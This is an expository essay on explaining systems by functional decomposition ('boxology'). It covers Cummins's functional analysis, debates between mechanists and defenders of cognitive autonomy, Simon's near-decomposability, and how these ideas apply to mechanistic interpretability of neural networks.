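# Explaining a system by its functional parts: the case for and against, from cognitive science to neural networks

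## What it means to explain a system by its functional parts

Functional decomposition means dividing a system into parts according to what each contributes to what the whole does. A mechanic does this when explaining an engine by its fuel pump and spark plugs, and a psychologist does it when explaining remembering by a short-term and a long-term store. Neuroscientists do it with regions of the brain. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, researchers do it with networks whose inner workings nobody designed. Critics call such an explanation "boxology" when they think its division into parts is poorly justified, after the labelled boxes and arrows usually used to present these explanations.

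### The steps, on an assembly line

The philosopher Robert Cummins's plainest example in *Functional Analysis* (1975) is the assembly line. Each point on the line has a task. If the line makes bicycles, it can do so because its workers and machines can do their tasks in a certain organised way.

An explanation of a bicycle assembly line begins with the line's ability to turn tubes, spokes and rubber into a rideable bicycle. That ability determines what counts as a contribution. The line also makes noise, and an engineer who wanted to explain the noise would divide the factory into different parts.

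The investigator next divides the job into an ordered list of tasks on paper: weld the frame, paint it, lace the wheels, fit them, adjust the brakes. The list doesn't yet mention any person or machine. The investigator then walks down the line to find out who or what does each task. Each task may have its own station, but two tasks may also share a machine, or a dozen people may each do a bit of the same task. Examining a part closely does not always reveal its job. McClamrock, in *Marr's Three Levels*, gives the example of an air valve in a carburettor, which can be a choke or a throttle depending on its place in the system.

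*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical paper on explainable AI, calls this matching of tasks to parts localisation. It also distinguishes functional decomposition, which divides a system by roles, from structural decomposition, which divides it by physical aspects such as size and shape. Investigators start with guesses at both and revise them until the two fit together, and they often have to infer a part long before they can observe it. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, gives the famous example of colour vision. The physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz explained the colours people see by three kinds of nerve fibre with overlapping sensitivities to red, green and blue. He admitted in 1868 that he had no anatomical basis for them. The theory still won acceptance because it predicted how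 colours mix, though physiologists did not find the receptors in the retina until the twentieth century.

The investigator then tests the result, for example by stopping a station. If the bicycles now come out unpainted but otherwise sound, that is evidence that the station did the painting. Researchers use the surgical term ablation for removing or neutralising a component to see what changes. The results can mislead even in a factory. Cutting the power to the building stops all production, but that doesn't show that the fuse box builds bicycles. A spare paint booth may also take over when the main one stops, so that stopping the main booth changes nothing even though it had painted every bicycle until then. Ablation measures what the rest of the line does without a part, and the investigator has to infer from that what the part was doing.

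Another test is to inspect half-finished bicycles between stations. Psychologists cannot inspect the steps of a mental process this way, so they look at which problems take people longer, what mistakes they make and what intermediate states they seem to pass through.

The last step is to show that the tasks done at each station, in this order, produce a bicycle. Without that, a list of stations doesn't explain how the bicycle gets made. The most demanding test is to build a second assembly line from the description and see what it produces. The builder need not use the same materials. In an electronic schematic, Cummins's other example, a symbol stands for any physical object with a certain capacity, and the lines between symbols show how the objects connect. Two radios made from very different components can therefore share one schematic.

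### Boxes and arrows in psychology

Cognitive psychologists borrowed the flow diagram from computer science in the middle of the twentieth century. The behaviourists who had trained them wanted psychology to avoid mental terms and explain behaviour by laws linking stimulus to response. Computers made it respectable to talk about the mind again, since programmers explain what a computer does by the operations in its program and rarely mention voltages. In this tradition, "information processing" means that one step takes in symbols or signals that carry information, changes them according to a rule and passes the result to another step. Each box in the diagram represents a step, and the arrows show where its result goes next. The standard diagram of memory from those years has separate boxes for the sensory registers, primary memory and secondary memory. *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive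 Psychology*, by a practising cognitive psychologist, treats this sort of "decompositional analysis" as the field's central explanatory strategy.

*Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, introduced one of the founding diagrams, the TOTE unit, short for Test-Operate-Test-Exit. Take someone sawing a board. The test is whether the wood is in two pieces. If it is not, the person saws and tests again; if it is, the unit ends. The sawing step contains two smaller TOTE units, one for pulling the arm back and one for pushing it forward, and these could be divided further. The book states that the arrows represent control, meaning which step runs next, and not energy or nerve impulses. It spends thirteen chapters on the theory before it mentions the brain, and then gives the brain fourteen pages. Miller, Galanter and Pribram deliberately postponed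 the question of where in the brain each function is carried out, and many later psychologists worked in the same order.

The vision scientist David Marr gave this approach its best-known vocabulary in 1982, when he distinguished three levels at which one can study an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. A calculator, for example, may compute the product of two numbers. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents the numbers and what procedure it uses to get the answer. Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), describes one machine that multiplies by the partial products children learn at school and another that multiplies by repeated addition; the two differ only at this level. The implementational level concerns the physical parts, such as gears, transistors or nerve cells. Most box-and-arrow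 diagrams describe the algorithmic level. A diagram can therefore be right about what people compute but wrong about the steps, and even one that gets the steps right may not show where in the brain they happen.

### The word "boxology"

Among programmers, "boxology" began as a mild joke about drawings. FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, took its entry *boxology* (1994) from the hackers' Jargon File. The entry puts the word under ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters), restricts it to box-and-arrow drawings and gives the sample sentence "His report has a lot of boxology in it." Philosophers used the word too. Terence Horgan and John Tienson, writing about connectionism in 1996, credited it to a book that Cummins published in 1983, so one of the strategy's main defenders seems to have used the name himself.

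In *Things about Things* (2001), Daniel Dennett used the word "boxology" for the layout of flow charts in cognitive science, and noted the fierce controversy over how to draw the connecting boxes. His own objection was to two idealising assumptions that he wanted theorists to try setting aside, one about how to capture the content of a mental state and the other about how whatever carries that content can be isolated from the outside world.

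Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *The Boxology of Self-Knowledge*, also joked about box diagrams, targeting a pair from a 2003 book by Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich. Their diagrams represented the mind's knowledge of itself with arrows running in and out of a "Belief Box", by way of a "Monitoring Mechanism" and a "Percept-to-Belief Mediator". Schwitzgebel posted his own model with a straight-faced explanation that the boxes stood for discrete processes and the arrows for causal or functional relations among them. One reader compared his drawing to burn marks on a tortilla. Asked whether he rejected such schemas altogether, Schwitzgebel said he was "somewhat suspicious" of them but that they might still have a role in some contexts. Beck and Clevenger (2017), in *The folly of boxology*, used the word "boxology" seriously, to criticize a stage-by-stage model of the mind that they thought neural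 data did not support.

### Four complaints under one word

People who say "boxology" may mean any of four things, and a given diagram can deserve one of the complaints without deserving the others.

Critics sometimes object that the boxes in a functional diagram only rename what they were meant to explain. In Molière's comedy, the doctors say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep. A box marked "face recogniser" explains about as little about how people recognise faces. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote in 1950 that once we have attributed behaviour to a mental event, we easily forget that we still have to account for the event. The usual reply is that each box must do a simpler job than the box that contains it, until the jobs are simple enough for physics or physiology to explain. That is a good reply where someone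 has carried the division that far, but the objection still applies to any diagram with a box that would need to be as intelligent as the whole person.

Better labels would not help if the parts are not separable. *Getting Past the Boxes*, a blog post on models of human performance, objects that drawing a model as boxes suggests relatively independent processes that could be studied in isolation. Its counterexample is a guitarist whose knowledge of a style, rules of thumb and trained fingers all shape the same bar of music at the same time. The example may show that these three levels work simultaneously, but it does not show that nothing in the production of music is separable. Whether a system's parts are separable is a question of fact, and the answer can differ between systems and between tasks within one system.

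A third worry is that theorists usually draw the boundaries between parts using everyday categories such as belief, memory or attention, and the causes at work in the brain may not follow those boundaries. Cummins compares this with the temptation in biology to think that the traits that interest us must correspond neatly to genes. Defenders answer that the categories cannot be badly wrong, because people predict one another very well in terms of beliefs and desires. Cummins replies that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted well too. He seems right that predictive success alone cannot settle where the boundaries lie. His point also applies to theorists who avoid mental vocabulary inside their models, because someone who trains a network still has to choose how to describe the inputs and the correct answers.

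The remaining complaint concerns time and feedback. In many diagrams the boxes run from left to right, as though each process finished before the next began. *Getting Past the Boxes* adds that the boxes tend to show what is inside the head and leave out the situation that perception and action depend on. This is true of many textbook figures, but boxes can also represent feedback through the world. The TOTE unit is a loop in which sawing changes the board and the test checks the result. Duration is harder to draw. The post suggests that theorists replace the row of steps with nested constraints, in which knowledge limits the choice of rules and rules limit what the fingers do. These constraints all act at once, at different speeds.

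### Artificial neural networks in brief

With an artificial neural network, investigators start from the opposite end. They have the complete wiring diagram, and they lack the labels.

A neuron in such a network is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed rule, the activation function:

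a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

With inputs 1 and 3, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5, the sum is −0.5. A common rule replaces negative sums with zero, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is 0. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed while the network runs, but the activations change with the input. Neurons that work in parallel form a layer, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a classification network as a chain of transformations that together turn an input into a score for each class.

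One could draw a neural network's entire computation as a single enormous diagram. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) does so in principle, and notes that the inputs and final outputs usually have a concrete meaning, while the variables in between typically have none. Such a diagram is exactly correct, but it doesn't explain, in terms a person can use, how the network does its task.

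Large language models use a design called the transformer. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. This list is the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and writes to. Attention heads carry information between tokens: for each token, a head computes how much weight to give to that token and to each earlier one, and brings over a weighted mixture of information from them. The neurons then work on each token separately. In outline,

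new stream = old stream + outputs of the attention heads + output of the neurons

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ablate a head by leaving out its term or replacing it with an average value. The caution from the factory example applies here too, because the later layers then receive a sum unlike those they received in training and may fail for that reason alone.

Researchers first tried to explain neural networks by the parts that engineers built in, which are neurons, heads and layers. They did so partly in homage to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the single nerve cell as the brain's basic unit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls using these built-in parts the naive approach. Many researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in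 its activations. If a layer has a thousand activations, its state is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The further that point lies along the direction for "this text is in French", for example, the more strongly the network represents that property. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis. Directions can also overlap, which lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

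An example from *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) shows how a feature can be evidence about a decomposition. A network reads the sum (5−((2−3)+7)) one symbol at a time. After the 3, it should represent −1 if it works out the inner brackets first, or 6 (5 − 2 + 3) if it keeps a running total from the left. Researchers train a small second network, called a diagnostic classifier, to read a number off the first network's activations, then compare that number with these two values. A match is evidence that the activations contain that value, but testing whether the network uses it to reach the answer requires an intervention such as ablation.

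A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections among them, that researchers say carries out a particular task, much as three or four stations on the bicycle line might together make the wheels. Researchers find circuits by following the same steps as before. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a cycle in which they decompose the network, guess what each component does, check the guesses, and then revise both the guesses and the choice of components.

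## Breaking a capacity into simpler capacities

Before looking for a system's parts, researchers have to say what they want to explain. Experimental psychologists have many candidates, which they call effects. In the McGurk effect, for example, people who hear one consonant while watching a mouth form another tend to hear something like the one the mouth seems to be making. Psychologists have confirmed this regularity well enough that it could be called a law. But citing the McGurk effect doesn't explain why a particular listener heard the wrong consonant, because the effect is just the fact that people hear the wrong consonant in those conditions.

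In 2000, Cummins argued against the deductive-nomological model of explanation, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had set out in 1948. According to that model, scientists explain an event by deducing it from a law and the initial conditions. Cummins thinks that a law only states what happens, and that prediction is often possible without explanation, and the reverse. People used tables to predict the tides for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the tables. Physicists understand quite well why a falling leaf swirls, but they have no hope of predicting its path. Fundamental physics is a special case, because there scientists can only say how things are. A law about livers or petrol engines holds only because of their constitution and organisation, so an explanation of the law should describe them.

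Most people are drawn to psychology by wanting to know how people see depth, learn a language or make plans, rather than by effects. Cummins calls these abilities capacities. He treats them as similar to dispositions such as solubility, but more complicated. Salt is soluble in that, other things being equal, it dissolves when put in water. We already know that people can understand Chinese, but it is very hard to say exactly what someone who understands Chinese can do. Effects usually take work to discover but are easy to state afterwards.

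### How the analysis works

Functional analysis, in Cummins's sense, explains a capacity D by breaking it into simpler ones. The analyst looks for capacities d₁, d₂, …, dₙ and a program, meaning any organisation one could draw as a flow chart, such that exercising d₁ to dₙ according to the program amounts to exercising D.

Someone who multiplies 27 by 32 on paper works out 2 × 27 = 54 and 30 × 27 = 810, then adds them to get 864. Along the way they multiply 2 by 7, and they add 5 and 1 in the tens column of the final sum. These capacities are much simpler than multiplying 27 by 32, but as far as anyone knows they are not capacities of the person's components. The whole person multiplies 2 by 7, just as the whole cook stirs the batter when following a recipe. A capacity can be analyzed into simpler ones without assigning each to its own component, although the bicycle line did have a station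 for each task, and engineers like to build machines that way because it makes faults easy to find and repair.

Cummins's 1983 book, *The Nature of Psychological Explanation*, has a more psychological example, which the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, retells. Someone with an afterimage looks at a wall and walks towards it, and the afterimage seems to shrink. Cummins analyses this into the capacities to tell whether an object is visually present, to determine the size of its image on the retina and its distance, and to compute its apparent size from the two. If the computation is roughly

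apparent size = size of retinal image × distance

then an ordinary object keeps its apparent size as the person approaches, because its retinal image grows while the distance falls. The retinal image of an afterimage can't grow. Halve the distance to the wall from four metres to two, and the computed size halves as well. The analysis explains an odd effect as a by-product of a useful capacity, and it does so without mentioning any part of the brain.

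Cummins used the same idea to define a function in 1975. Relative to an analysis of what a system can do, x has the function of doing F in that system if and only if x can do F there and the analysis adequately explains the system's capacity partly by citing x's ability to do F. Hempel and Ernest Nagel had assumed that stating the heart's function explains why animals have hearts. Cummins objected that although the heart's pumping explains circulation, nobody can deduce from circulation that an animal has a heart, because surgeons can keep blood moving with an artificial pump.

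This definition would include some very dull analyses, so Cummins proposed three measures of how interesting an analysis is: how much less sophisticated the sub-capacities are than the original capacity, how different in kind they are, and how complex their organisation must be to produce it. The third rises with the other two, because simpler and more dissimilar sub-capacities need more organising. His deliberately trivial example was the noise of the circulatory system, in which each part makes a sound, the sounds combine, and the heart supplies the throb. This analysis is true, but it explains a noise by smaller noises that need almost no organisation to produce it. Explaining how a machine solves logic problems by its capacity to store ones and zeros scores highly on all three measures. Cummins admitted that there is no sharp line between the two cases, which he said "may be philosophically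 disappointing" but could not be helped.

### The little person in the box

The requirement that sub-capacities be simpler is also relevant to the complaint that labelling a box "face recogniser" only renames what the box was meant to explain. Philosophers often present this complaint as a regress. The box might as well contain a little person, or homunculus, who looks at the image and recognises the face. If we explain the homunculus's ability by a smaller homunculus in a smaller box, the explanation never ends.

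In a 1968 article on tacit knowledge, Jerry Fodor imagined a little man, or homunculus, in the head who looks up the instructions for tying shoes. He argued that the story is harmless if the instructions eventually break down into operations that the nervous system can perform without further instructions. Cummins cites the article as the clearest statement of how functions and this kind of analysis fit together. Daniel Dennett added in the 1970s that a team of homunculi is progress as long as each member is more stupid than the team, and that the analyst can keep replacing them with stupider ones until a machine can do the work. William Lycan later stressed that the levels continue down through biology, so what counts as structure at one level has a function when seen from the level below.

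Multiplication can be broken down into steps that switches can carry out, and nobody thinks a switch understands arithmetic. Long multiplication needs only products of single digits and some addition. A machine can get those products by adding repeatedly or by looking them up in a table of a hundred entries. Binary addition comes down to adding two digits that are each 0 or 1. The digit to write down is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and the digit to carry is 1 if both are. A few switches can work out both results.

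Psychologists have rarely got this far with the capacities that interest them. John Hummel and Irving Biederman's 1992 model of object recognition, JIM, describes objects as arrangements of simple solids such as blocks, cylinders and cones. One of its seven layers is supposed to find axes of symmetry, but Hummel and Biederman supplied those values by hand, "admittedly assuming" a solution to what they called a difficult problem. The model therefore still contains a homunculus that finds axes of symmetry, though it is a fairly small one that they openly acknowledged. The "central executive" in Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's model of working memory needs closer scrutiny, because its name makes it easy for theorists to assign it every job that the other components can't do.

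### Two machines that multiply

A complete analysis may still be the wrong one. Cummins's two multipliers, one using the school method of partial products and the other using repeated addition, give the same answer to every problem, so nobody could tell them apart by checking their answers. Their timing is different. Take 35 as the number to multiply, and count each addition, and each row of partial products, as one step:

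| Multiplier | Answer | Steps by repeated addition | Steps by partial products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 420 | 12 | 3 |
| 24 | 840 | 24 | 3 |
| 96 | 3,360 | 96 | 3 |
| 120 | 4,200 | 120 | 5 |

For 24 × 35, the school method has one row for 4 × 35 = 140, another for 20 × 35 = 700, and one addition. It has the same number of steps for 12 × 35. In general it takes 2k − 1 steps for a multiplier of k digits, while repeated addition takes as many steps as the multiplier itself. The repeated adder therefore needs twice as long for 24 × N as for 12 × N, whatever N is. Cummins calls this the linearity effect. (In three places the online manuscript of his paper has the name of the school-method machine where the sense requires the other one.)

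The linearity effect is the evidence that separates two theories of multiplication, though nobody would build a theory just to explain it. This is why Cummins thinks effects matter even though capacities are the main target. He cites a stronger case from 1992, when Paul Smolensky, Géraldine Legendre and Yoshiro Miyata showed that for every parser written in a certain symbolic programming language, there is a neural network that parses the same sentences in the same way. Because the parser and the network produce the same parses, researchers would have to decide between them by looking at their side effects, which differ.

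Side effects can also mislead. Cummins imagines a third machine that multiplies by some other method, calculates how long a repeated adder would have taken, and waits that long before it answers. An investigator might detect this by disabling the timer and finding that the machine still multiplies. Very large problems might also reveal it, if the time needed to calculate the delay doesn't grow in proportion to the multiplier. Psychologists have had a dispute of this form over mental imagery. When people imagine turning an object, the time they take may be a side effect of turning something like a mental picture. Or they may be using what they know about real objects to estimate how long a real turn would take, in which case the timing is itself an exercise of a capacity.

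*Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) discusses a timing experiment that Saul Sternberg ran in the 1960s. He showed people a list of numbers, waited, then showed them one more number and asked them to pull one lever if it had been on the list and another if it had not. If people checked a list of five one number at a time and stopped at a match, they would need three comparisons on average to find a number and five to establish that it was missing, so they should be quicker to say yes. Sternberg found that both answers took equally long, and concluded that people check the whole list before answering, even after they have found the number. The result is strong evidence against the simplest search that stops at a match. It is weaker evidence that people check the numbers one at a time, because someone who compared them all at once and waited for every comparison to finish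 would also take equally long either way.

### Functions for almost anything

Cummins defines a function relative to a capacity that someone has chosen to analyse, and critics think this definition counts too many things as functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* collects the standard cases. In Paul Griffiths's example, a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe happens to work as a one-way valve. It contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow, so it seems to have a function. Ruth Millikan pointed out that the heart makes a thumping noise that doctors can listen to, though biologists don't say that thumping is a function of the heart.

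Cummins can accept that the heart functions as a noise-maker relative to the capacity to make noise. But he would say that this analysis scores badly on his three measures, and so does the analysis of the dirty pipe, which explains why water doesn't get through by citing something that blocks water. Some philosophers find these measures vague. In 2001, Paul Sheldon Davies proposed the firmer restriction that an effect counts as a function only if it contributes to a larger capacity in a hierarchically organised system. This lets Davies exclude the breastbone vibrations that the heartbeat causes, because they contribute nothing to circulation or any related capacity.

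A part's function depends on which capacity an analyst chooses to explain, but this seems less damaging than it sounds, because the analyst can't choose what contributes to that capacity. The heart's pumping helps explain how blood circulates and its sound doesn't, whichever of them the analyst finds interesting. It would be a mistake, though, to say that a part has a certain function without saying which capacity one had in mind.

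Broken parts are harder for Cummins's account to handle. Karen Neander objected that a malformed heart may be unable to pump, yet biologists still classify it as a heart, something that is supposed to pump. She defines a part's function as whatever natural selection favoured it for in the past. Cummins accepts that a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping, and Davies agrees that, strictly speaking, natural traits cannot malfunction. Ron Amundson and George Lauder add that anatomists can recognise a malformed heart by its structure and its relation to the hearts of other species, without mentioning function. Cummins also argues against evolutionary definitions by pointing out that if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, biologists would still want to know how their wings enable them to fly.

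Peter Godfrey-Smith concluded in 1993 that two kinds of question need two notions of function, and he was probably right. We need Cummins's notion to explain how a system does something, but a different one to say that a part is failing at its job, because a part's current causal role doesn't determine what the part is supposed to do.

### A way and the way

People have built a machine out of Tinker-toys, a children's construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe. Craver observes in *When mechanistic models explain* that nobody thinks a blueprint of its gears explains how humans play the game. Cummins raises the same difficulty about computer models of the mind. Finding any way to recover a three-dimensional scene from two retinal images takes great ingenuity, but a programmer who has found one still has to give some reason to think that brains do it that way.

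In a passage that Weiskopf quotes, Craver writes that if the boxes and arrows in a diagram don't correspond to component entities and activities, the diagram either redescribes the phenomenon or shows how it could possibly come about. Weiskopf answers that a possible explanation differs from the actual one mostly in the evidence for it, and that psychologists can get evidence about an analysis that mentions no components. Suppose someone breaks down a child's ability to do division into the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. In 1983, Cummins required independent grounds for attributing each of these abilities to the child. If a child could divide correctly but failed every test of multiplication, those tests would show, without a brain scan, that the analysis was wrong about that child.

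That reply counters the claim that only physical parts can turn a possible explanation into an actual one, but behaviour may still fit more than one analysis. Two grammars may generate the same sentences, and Cummins says that a grammar explains a speaker's abilities only if the speaker's internal structure instantiates it. He adds that one structure may instantiate several grammars, each of which would then explain what the speaker can do. Weiskopf regards this acceptance of several grammars as a peculiarity of Cummins's view about meaning, and leaves open whether further facts could settle which grammar a speaker uses. Researchers face a similar choice when rival circuits seem to explain a trained network equally well.

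### Capacities that nobody can specify first

Multiplication is an unusually convenient example because arithmetic fixes the right answer independently of how any machine computes it. Cummins contrasts it with chess. A chess player can be treated as a function from positions to moves, but good players choose different moves in the same position, and one player may choose differently on different days. Playing good chess therefore doesn't consist in computing any single function. In practice, he says, the only way to specify a chess function is to write a program that computes it. The program then supplies both the explanation and the thing to be explained, so two different programs do not explain the same thing. An investigator can still ask which program better predicts what people do, but Cummins doubts that this is enough, because a theory can fit all the data and contain nothing about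 the underlying process.

A looser specification avoids part of the trouble. It could require that a chess player make only legal moves and win a certain proportion of games against opponents of known strength, which identifies a capacity without giving an algorithm. But a program that examines millions of positions may meet this specification as easily as a grandmaster who considers a few, so it is much too loose to show how people play. The investigator has to add facts about people, such as which moves they consider, how long they take and what mistakes they make. The specification therefore grows with the analysis, which makes rival analyses harder to compare than they were for the multipliers, though not impossible.

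A related difficulty is that anyone who works from the task downwards must already have some idea how to do the task. A programmer who has no idea how to bid in bridge can't write a program that bids. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a neural network on examples, but, as Cummins remarked in 2000, they may then have little idea how the network does the task.

### Is a functional analysis an unfinished mechanism?

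Philosophers disagree about whether a well-supported functional analysis explains a capacity on its own or needs neuroscientists to complete it. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver, in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), hold that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms with some of the structure missing, and that filling in the structure turns a sketch into a full mechanistic explanation. Their argument starts from the fact that activities and the things that perform them depend on each other. If a telephone number is stored, something must store it, so a list of activities leaves out part of what the behaviour depends on. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post announcing the paper, Piccinini adds that psychologists and neuroscientists therefore describe aspects of the same mechanisms. A later paper, *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness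 Question*, objects that Piccinini and Craver make a claim about what functional analyses are but support it with reasons that bear on what functional analyses should be.

Weiskopf, in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, rejects this view entirely. He thinks psychologists may divide up the mind in ways that neuroscientists don't, and that a cognitive model can be an adequate explanation by itself. The arrow lengths and box shapes in Baddeley's diagram of working memory represent nothing, unlike the width of the gap in a drawing of a synapse, which represents a real distance. The diagram is sketchy, but psychologists can fill in much of the missing detail without mentioning neurons, for instance by finding out what format each store keeps its contents in and what controls access to it. Weiskopf compares this to the way economists explain a central bank's influence on commercial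 banks by the borrowing rate and reserve requirements it sets, without needing to ask where in space any of this happens.

Piccinini and Craver reply that a structural component may be so spread out that nobody can describe it tidily. Weiskopf thinks this concedes too much, since almost any complex system would then count as a mechanism. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what counts as a part. If a part must have a fairly definite location, many good cognitive models don't describe mechanisms. They do if a part can be anything that does the job, however scattered, and psychologists then lose very little by admitting it. Herbert Simon instead proposed drawing the boundaries around things that interact strongly with one another, which is the idea behind near-decomposability, the subject of the next section.

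In an earlier paper, Weiskopf defends the bolder claim that some components of a good model may correspond to no part of the system. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter's model of how people understand sentences uses a single limited quantity called activation. This quantity stands for a mixture of neurotransmitter function, metabolic support and the condition of the connections, rather than any one thing in the brain. Treating the mixture as one quantity still helps explain why readers with brain injuries, and some healthy readers, understand less. The example supports Weiskopf well because the quantity summarises something real.

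Weiskopf's other main case is weaker. JIM has to keep track of which features belong to the same solid, and it does this by making the relevant cells fire in step. The cells communicate through "fast enabling links", which carry signals infinitely fast. Hummel and Biederman knew that this was false of the brain. Weiskopf calls the links a useful fiction, and notes that JIM, like people, copes well when an object changes size or position or appears in mirror image, and does worse when the picture is rotated. These similarities support JIM's account of how objects are represented, but they aren't evidence about how distant cells manage to fire together, which Weiskopf agrees is poorly understood. It seems fair to call that part of the model a "sketch", even if it is unfair to call the rest one.

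Rumana partly agrees with each side. If someone asks why a participant in Sternberg's experiment took no longer to answer when the number was missing from the list, "She checks the whole list either way" is a sufficient answer, even though it mentions no part of the brain. But if someone wants to know everything that made a difference to one particular response, an answer that leaves out the brain is incomplete. Psychologists often defend leaving it out by saying that the same analysis can apply to people with different brains. Rumana points out that this is no advantage when there is only one response to explain.

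Rumana then argues that functional analysis may also differ from mechanistic explanation because it involves the task. In Sternberg's experiment, ink marks formed digits, the digits stood for numbers, and the test number was or was not on the list. Given the instructions, these facts made one lever the correct one to pull. None of them is part of the participant, but they are paralleled by the processing of the participant, who takes in the marks, represents the numbers, checks the list, reaches a verdict and pulls a lever. On her account, a functional analysis explains how people answer correctly by showing that their steps correspond to the structure of the task. The correspondence runs in only one direction, because the processing has details that the task lacks. For example, nothing in the task requires people to go on checking after they have found a match.

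Her conclusion holds only if what makes an answer correct is independent of the mechanism that produces it. Those who think the correct response is the one that natural selection shaped the mechanism to give will see no new ingredient here and can keep Piccinini and Craver's view. A defender of that view might also say that the task is part of what we want to explain, not part of the explanation, since arithmetic makes 840 the right answer to 24 × 35 but is not one of the things that happen inside either multiplier. That is true, and the gears or switches are enough to explain why the machine prints 840. But to explain why it gets the answer right, we also have to show that its steps correspond to facts about multiplication, and a complete list of its parts and their movements would not include those facts.

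## When a system can be taken apart

An analyst can divide a task on paper wherever it is convenient, but the parts of a real system affect one another, so a finding about one part studied alone may be false once the part is back in place. Jerry Fodor wrote in 1983 that science goes well where nature has "joints to carve it at", meaning fairly simple subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do in the whole. Herbert Simon had described systems with such joints two decades earlier.

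### Rooms and cubicles

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. At first the temperature varies widely between cubicles. A few hours later the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is almost the same throughout the building. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow what happens.

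A system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact much more strongly within groups than between them. In the short run, each group behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each group depends on the others only in aggregate. For example, a room's temperature depends on the average temperature of the room next door, not on which cubicle in that room used to be warmer. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) shows mathematically that such a system can be represented as a set of independent subsystems plus a smaller system with one variable for each subsystem.

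To check whether a system is nearly decomposable, an investigator writes the strength of every interaction in a square table, listing members of the same group next to each other. If the system is nearly decomposable, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some threshold. The investigator chooses the threshold, so near decomposability is a matter of degree. Simon says that very few conceivable systems would be nearly decomposable, but that such systems are common in nature. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa denies that the brain is one of them.

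Simon identifies groups by which parts interact strongly, not by which are close together, because nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances. He admits an exception in his own field, economics. Most industries deal mainly with a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them, so the table has one set of large numbers outside the blocks. A transformer's residual stream seems to be a similar exception, because every layer reads from it and writes to it.

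### Four quantities in two pairs

The smallest useful example has two rooms with two cubicles each. Let a₁ and a₂ be the temperatures in one room, and b₁ and b₂ those in the other. Heat flows between cubicles in the same room at rate 1 for each degree of difference, and across each of the four links between the rooms at rate e. So

da₁/dt = (a₂ − a₁) + e(b₁ − a₁) + e(b₂ − a₁)

and the other three equations have the same form. If we subtract the equation for a₂ from the one for a₁, the other room drops out:

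d(a₁ − a₂)/dt = −(2 + 2e)(a₁ − a₂)

Write A and B for the average temperatures of the two rooms. Averaging the equations in each room and subtracting gives

d(A − B)/dt = −4e(A − B)

Both differences shrink exponentially, and what matters is how far apart the two rates are.

| | e = 0.01 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which a difference within a room shrinks | 2.02 | 3 | 4 |
| Rate at which the difference between rooms shrinks | 0.04 | 2 | 4 |
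| Difference between rooms that remains when a difference within a room is down to 5% | 94% | 14% | 5% |

Suppose e is 0.01 and the cubicles start at 40 and 20 degrees in one room and 14 and 6 in the other. After two units of time, the cubicles in the first room are at about 29.4 and 29.1 degrees, and those in the second are at about 10.8 and 10.7. Someone who had studied the first room alone would have predicted 30 for both of its cubicles, an error of less than a degree. Temperatures even out about fifty times faster within a room than between rooms, so for a long time each room has nearly one temperature while the two rooms' temperatures still differ widely.

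When e is 0.5, there is no such period. The equation for the averages is still exact, but an average is no longer a good estimate of a particular cubicle's temperature, because the differences within a room last almost as long as the difference between the rooms. At e = 1, all the links are equally strong, so any other pairing of the cubicles would work equally well.

This example is linear, unlike many real systems. Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, calls the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic", because the links that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. For instance, if a sprinkler goes off at 30 degrees, a little heat leaking through a well-insulated wall can flood a room. Neural networks contain many such thresholds, because a small change in a neuron's inputs can move their sum from just below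 zero to just above. A small number in the table is therefore good evidence of a small effect only when nothing downstream amplifies it.

### Two watchmakers

Simon used a parable to argue that evolution would favour systems with separable parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep telephoning them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer, and he loses his shop. Hora prospers because he first builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is working on.

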